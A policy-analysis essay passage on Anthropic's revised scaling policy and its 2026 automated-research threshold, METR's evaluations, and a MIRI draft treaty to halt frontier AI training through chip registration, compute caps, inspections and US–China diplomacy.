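Anthropic's official explanation for the change is close to Bourgon's argument. The company describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes however that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. He says some companies he declines to name, not far behind the frontier, would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

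Karnofsky's reason does not quite show that the race is something other than a coordination failure. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such a failure, each player would most like to race while the other stops, would rather both stop than both race, and likes stopping alone least. Such a player also treats a rival's pause as an opportunity, which is why the players need an enforceable agreement. Karnofsky would need to show that the companies prefer a race to a stop by everyone, perhaps because they think the danger is small or expect to win.

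There may well be such companies. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei suggest that their firms would accept a general slowdown, but this is weak evidence, since an executive risks little by wishing for something that looks impossible. If Karnofsky is right about the others, a voluntary pact among companies would fail, and Bourgon would have a stronger case for bringing in governments, which can bind a company that does not want to stop. It would be a bigger problem for him if whole governments also wanted to continue. He thinks some do at present, because their leaders have not understood the risk, and he hopes they will change their minds.

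### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

The new policy was tested in the autumn of 2026. Version 3.4 sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further. Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one. If compute normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the rate would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. Making researchers twice as productive might achieve much less.

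In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

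METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and may not apply to messier work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

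A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Karnofsky writes that under the earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed the comparable line would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Under version 3.4, the declaration did not require this unless Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival was close. Bourgon's 2023 prediction has therefore held up on its main point, because the commitment to stop disappeared before the company had to honour it. The episode does not show that money was the cause. Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone would make the world less safe, and Bourgon largely agrees.

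Karnofsky expected a company to report its risks more honestly once a bad finding no longer forced it to stop, and some evidence supports him. Anthropic declared that it had crossed the line, and it let an outside evaluator see private data and publish its disagreement. But the public wording in August was more reassuring than the private wording, even though no pause was at stake by then. METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Competition limits what a company will publish as well as whether it will stop, so the pressure Bourgon described also affects transparency, the main thing the new policy offers the public.

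## How a halt would work and whether it could hold

Governments could not enforce a halt today even if they agreed on one. They don't know where all the AI chips are, and they can't check what the chips are doing. Bourgon wants an off switch to close that gap. "Branding is hard," he conceded in Ottawa, according to the Canadian House of Commons' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025), because the name can suggest that he wants to shut down all AI development. His proposals and MIRI's list of preparatory steps suggest that an off switch needs at least:

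- a record of where AI chips are, who owns them and how many are connected;
- ways to tell what a group of chips is doing that a rival country would also trust;
- laws that let officials inspect a data centre and stop a training run;
- trained inspectors, and a body that sets the limits and updates them;
- a direct line between officials in Washington and Beijing.

Bourgon told Greenberg that governments have selfish reasons to build much of this anyway. A system that can design cancer drugs can also design bioweapons, so governments will want to know who is training such systems, whatever they think about superintelligence.

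### Why chips are the point of control

Algorithms are easy to copy, but few companies can make the chips that run them. Bourgon says three companies design the chips in large data centres, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of them, and one Dutch company builds the machines TSMC needs. He thinks large data centres would be easier to prevent than uranium enrichment programmes, because uranium is "just rocks in the ground". The biggest centres also use as much electricity as a small city, and their power lines are visible in satellite images.

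MIRI's technical governance team built its draft treaty around this bottleneck. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add that only two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. They acknowledge that the bottleneck is incomplete, because China is developing its own supply chain and smugglers have probably already brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity. Taiwan is a diplomatic problem, since China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without having joined the treaty behind them, and the team would copy that arrangement.

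### What the draft agreement would forbid and allow

Bourgon calls the draft a first attempt by a team of six, and the team calls its numbers guesses. The draft would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be capped lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because many of them were already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and anyone can download some of them.

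Owners would have to register any connected group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility. They would keep ownership and could use the chips remotely. Members would track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. The draft would also restrict research into better AI chips, more efficient training of general AI, and training spread over many small sites.

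The agreement would still allow the applications that Bourgon told the Canadian committee he wants to keep. Hobbyists could train small models, and researchers could keep working on medical diagnosis, climate models and robots for particular tasks. The agreement's technical body could even allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it judged safe, such as self-driving cars.

A member with credible evidence of a violation could act against the violator, whether or not that country had signed. It would normally begin with sanctions, but it could also sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, strike data centres, the proposal that made Yudkowsky's article notorious. Other members would promise not to treat these measures as aggression. That promise would not bind a country outside the agreement, and a nuclear-armed member might break it if its own data centres were the target.

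### Whether someone could train in secret

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so sixteen could in theory perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a training run uses 40% of their capacity, it gets 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which cuts the times to 7.3 days and two years. By either estimate, someone with sixteen unregistered chips could break the ban during a ten-year halt. The team does not expect a model trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, so larger hidden clusters matter more. The table uses the team's assumptions.

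| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy it is to find | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Hard below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

Clusters of around a thousand chips are the most worrying, because they might escape notice and could pass the limit in under two weeks. But a run a hundred times larger than the limit would take them more than three years, and suppliers, technicians and researchers would have to keep it secret throughout. The draft offers asylum to anyone who reports such a project. Its timetable is less convincing, because the treaty text gives countries 120 days to register every covered cluster, while the team's own plan allows two years for the smallest.

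Inspectors at registered sites would use cameras, measure power and rerun declared work. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could limit a data centre to running models. Bourgon would prefer to build the checks into the chips. A chip might stop working, for example, unless it received a new licence every month. He told Greenberg that most of the hardware for this exists, and that the main difficulty is stopping a hostile owner from tampering with it. The team thinks a robust version would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the chips would have to be switched off unless inspectors were on site.

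For suspected secret sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of a demand from the agreement's Executive Council. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to an inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Neither would be likely to sign without that protection, but with it, the inspections would least constrain the two countries most able to cheat. Each would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence about the other.

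### Why Bourgon calls it a stopgap

A fixed compute limit also gets weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 (3¹⁰) in ten years, and a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could do what would take almost 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. The chip limit would weaken just as quickly. After one year, about five H100s could do the work of sixteen, and after three years one would be more than enough. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would soon have to monitor home computers, which the team thinks would be wrong and may be impossible.

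The research limits are meant to slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. If they reduced the yearly gain to 50%, algorithms would still become about 58 times more efficient in ten years and 3,300 times in twenty. At 10% a year, the gains would be only 2.6-fold and 6.7-fold. A long halt therefore depends more on how well governments can restrain research than on where they set the first compute limit. Restraining research is also harder than limiting compute, because ideas are easier to hide than data centres. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

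Bourgon doesn't think this kind of agreement could work for 50 years. He pointed out to Greenberg that a human brain runs on 20 watts, which suggests that AI could become far more efficient, and that someone might test the decisive ideas with very little compute. He hopes for "something like 10 or 20 years", in which people would have to solve alignment and decide who should control superintelligence. But he also warned the Senate that alignment might take generations, in which case the halt could fail before the research is finished.

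A halt that began now would probably need closer monitoring of the strongest existing models than the draft describes, and the monitoring would have to be more intrusive the longer governments wait. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, the team did not think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. By autumn 2026, however, METR was tentatively attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. If models already in use can find better algorithms, inspectors must also check what people ask those models to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether chips are training a new model.

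### Surveillance and Ball's case against a ban

The research limits would require governments to monitor people as well as machines. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but around 70,000 people attend the main conferences and millions know the basics. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 offers an American precedent because it makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

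Bourgon told Greenberg that he does not want to live in a police state and that a halt would not need to catch everyone. He compared it with the taboo on altering human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. Tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this, but those who try it lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. A taboo could well discourage many AI researchers too. But it would have to overcome much larger financial rewards, and the draft is based on the view that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once.

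Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects the companies to solve alignment, but it is weaker coming from MIRI, which thinks they probably won't, in which case nobody would control the superintelligence.

Dean Ball, who was due to debate Bourgon at Yale, worries about tyranny from the other direction. He argued against Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball first raises the same problem of definition as Guilmain, and adds that a law would ban useful systems along with dangerous ones. He expects that by about 2030 an AI could outdo people at law and coding and speed up many sciences without threatening anyone. In practice, he says,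 legislators would pick some future version of GPT and declare it too frightening.

Ball's description fits a compute limit too. The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intends. The limit would certainly block some harmless and valuable models. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Whether the limit is worth the loss of those models depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Ball put the chance at 0.01% when his host asked, though he later said he had made up the number on the spot. Bourgon's most hopeful figure is 25%.

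Ball's second objection is harder to answer. He argues that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would need an exception for some approved group. He says this group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". The team lists an internationally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt. Under the draft, the Executive Council could also amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. Such a body might be safer than a race between companies, but the draft contains little about how ordinary citizens could hold it to account.

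Ball would rather keep the law flexible and let society adapt. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Ball gives an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within twenty years and favours layers of technical defences together with private governance. Bourgon wants defences too, but he told Owens Pierre after the Yale event that "you can't play defense". There are too many possible targets, and an attacker needs to find only one that nobody has protected. This is a good argument about bioweapons and hacking, but it does not show that a worldwide halt is practical, and Ball doubts that countries would cooperate on one.

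### The route through Washington and Beijing

In 2023 Bourgon proposed an American-led coalition that would use export controls to stop outsiders from importing advanced chips or building the capacity to make them. By May 2026 he was describing an agreement that would begin with the US and China and spread to their allies. The two approaches conflict somewhat. Export controls can slow China down, but they also give it a stronger reason to make its own chips, and a second supply chain would weaken the bottleneck that a halt depends on.

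He suggested to Greenberg that the two governments start with something small. American companies mostly keep their best models private, while Chinese companies often publish theirs for anyone to download. The governments could agree to bar companies from publishing models with dangerous hacking abilities. Bourgon argued that China values stability, and that each side could easily check the other's compliance because publishing a model is a public act. Later the governments could disclose large data centres, notify each other of major training runs and count their chips. They have already agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Bourgon doesn't expect a full treaty overnight, but he also doesn't think there are 10 or 20 years to build up to one.

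Arms control offers some encouragement. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the great powers scrap warships they already had, and a 10²⁴ limit would likewise be set below what existing training runs have used. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. Scher and colleagues caution that precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they will work. Nuclear weapons still spread to India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the non-proliferation treaty, and to North Korea, which left it. The world has so far survived those failures, but MIRI thinks it might not survive a single failure with superintelligence.

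Bourgon sees other differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do after they had destroyed two cities. Nuclear weapons also earned nobody much money. Both differences make political will harder to find, and he admits that it is missing. He takes hope from Ronald Reagan, who was depressed after watching *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, and later negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bourgon thinks that if Donald Trump came to believe in the danger, he might enjoy making a deal of that size with Xi Jinping. He may be right, but the comparison is limited because Reagan already knew that nuclear weapons were real before he saw the film.

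In May, Bourgon complained that the US and China had no good official channel for discussing AI. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US had announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks included this. The dialogue supplies the kind of channel Bourgon wanted, and the military understanding resembles the earlier one on nuclear launches. Neither government has announced a limit on training or a plan to count chips.
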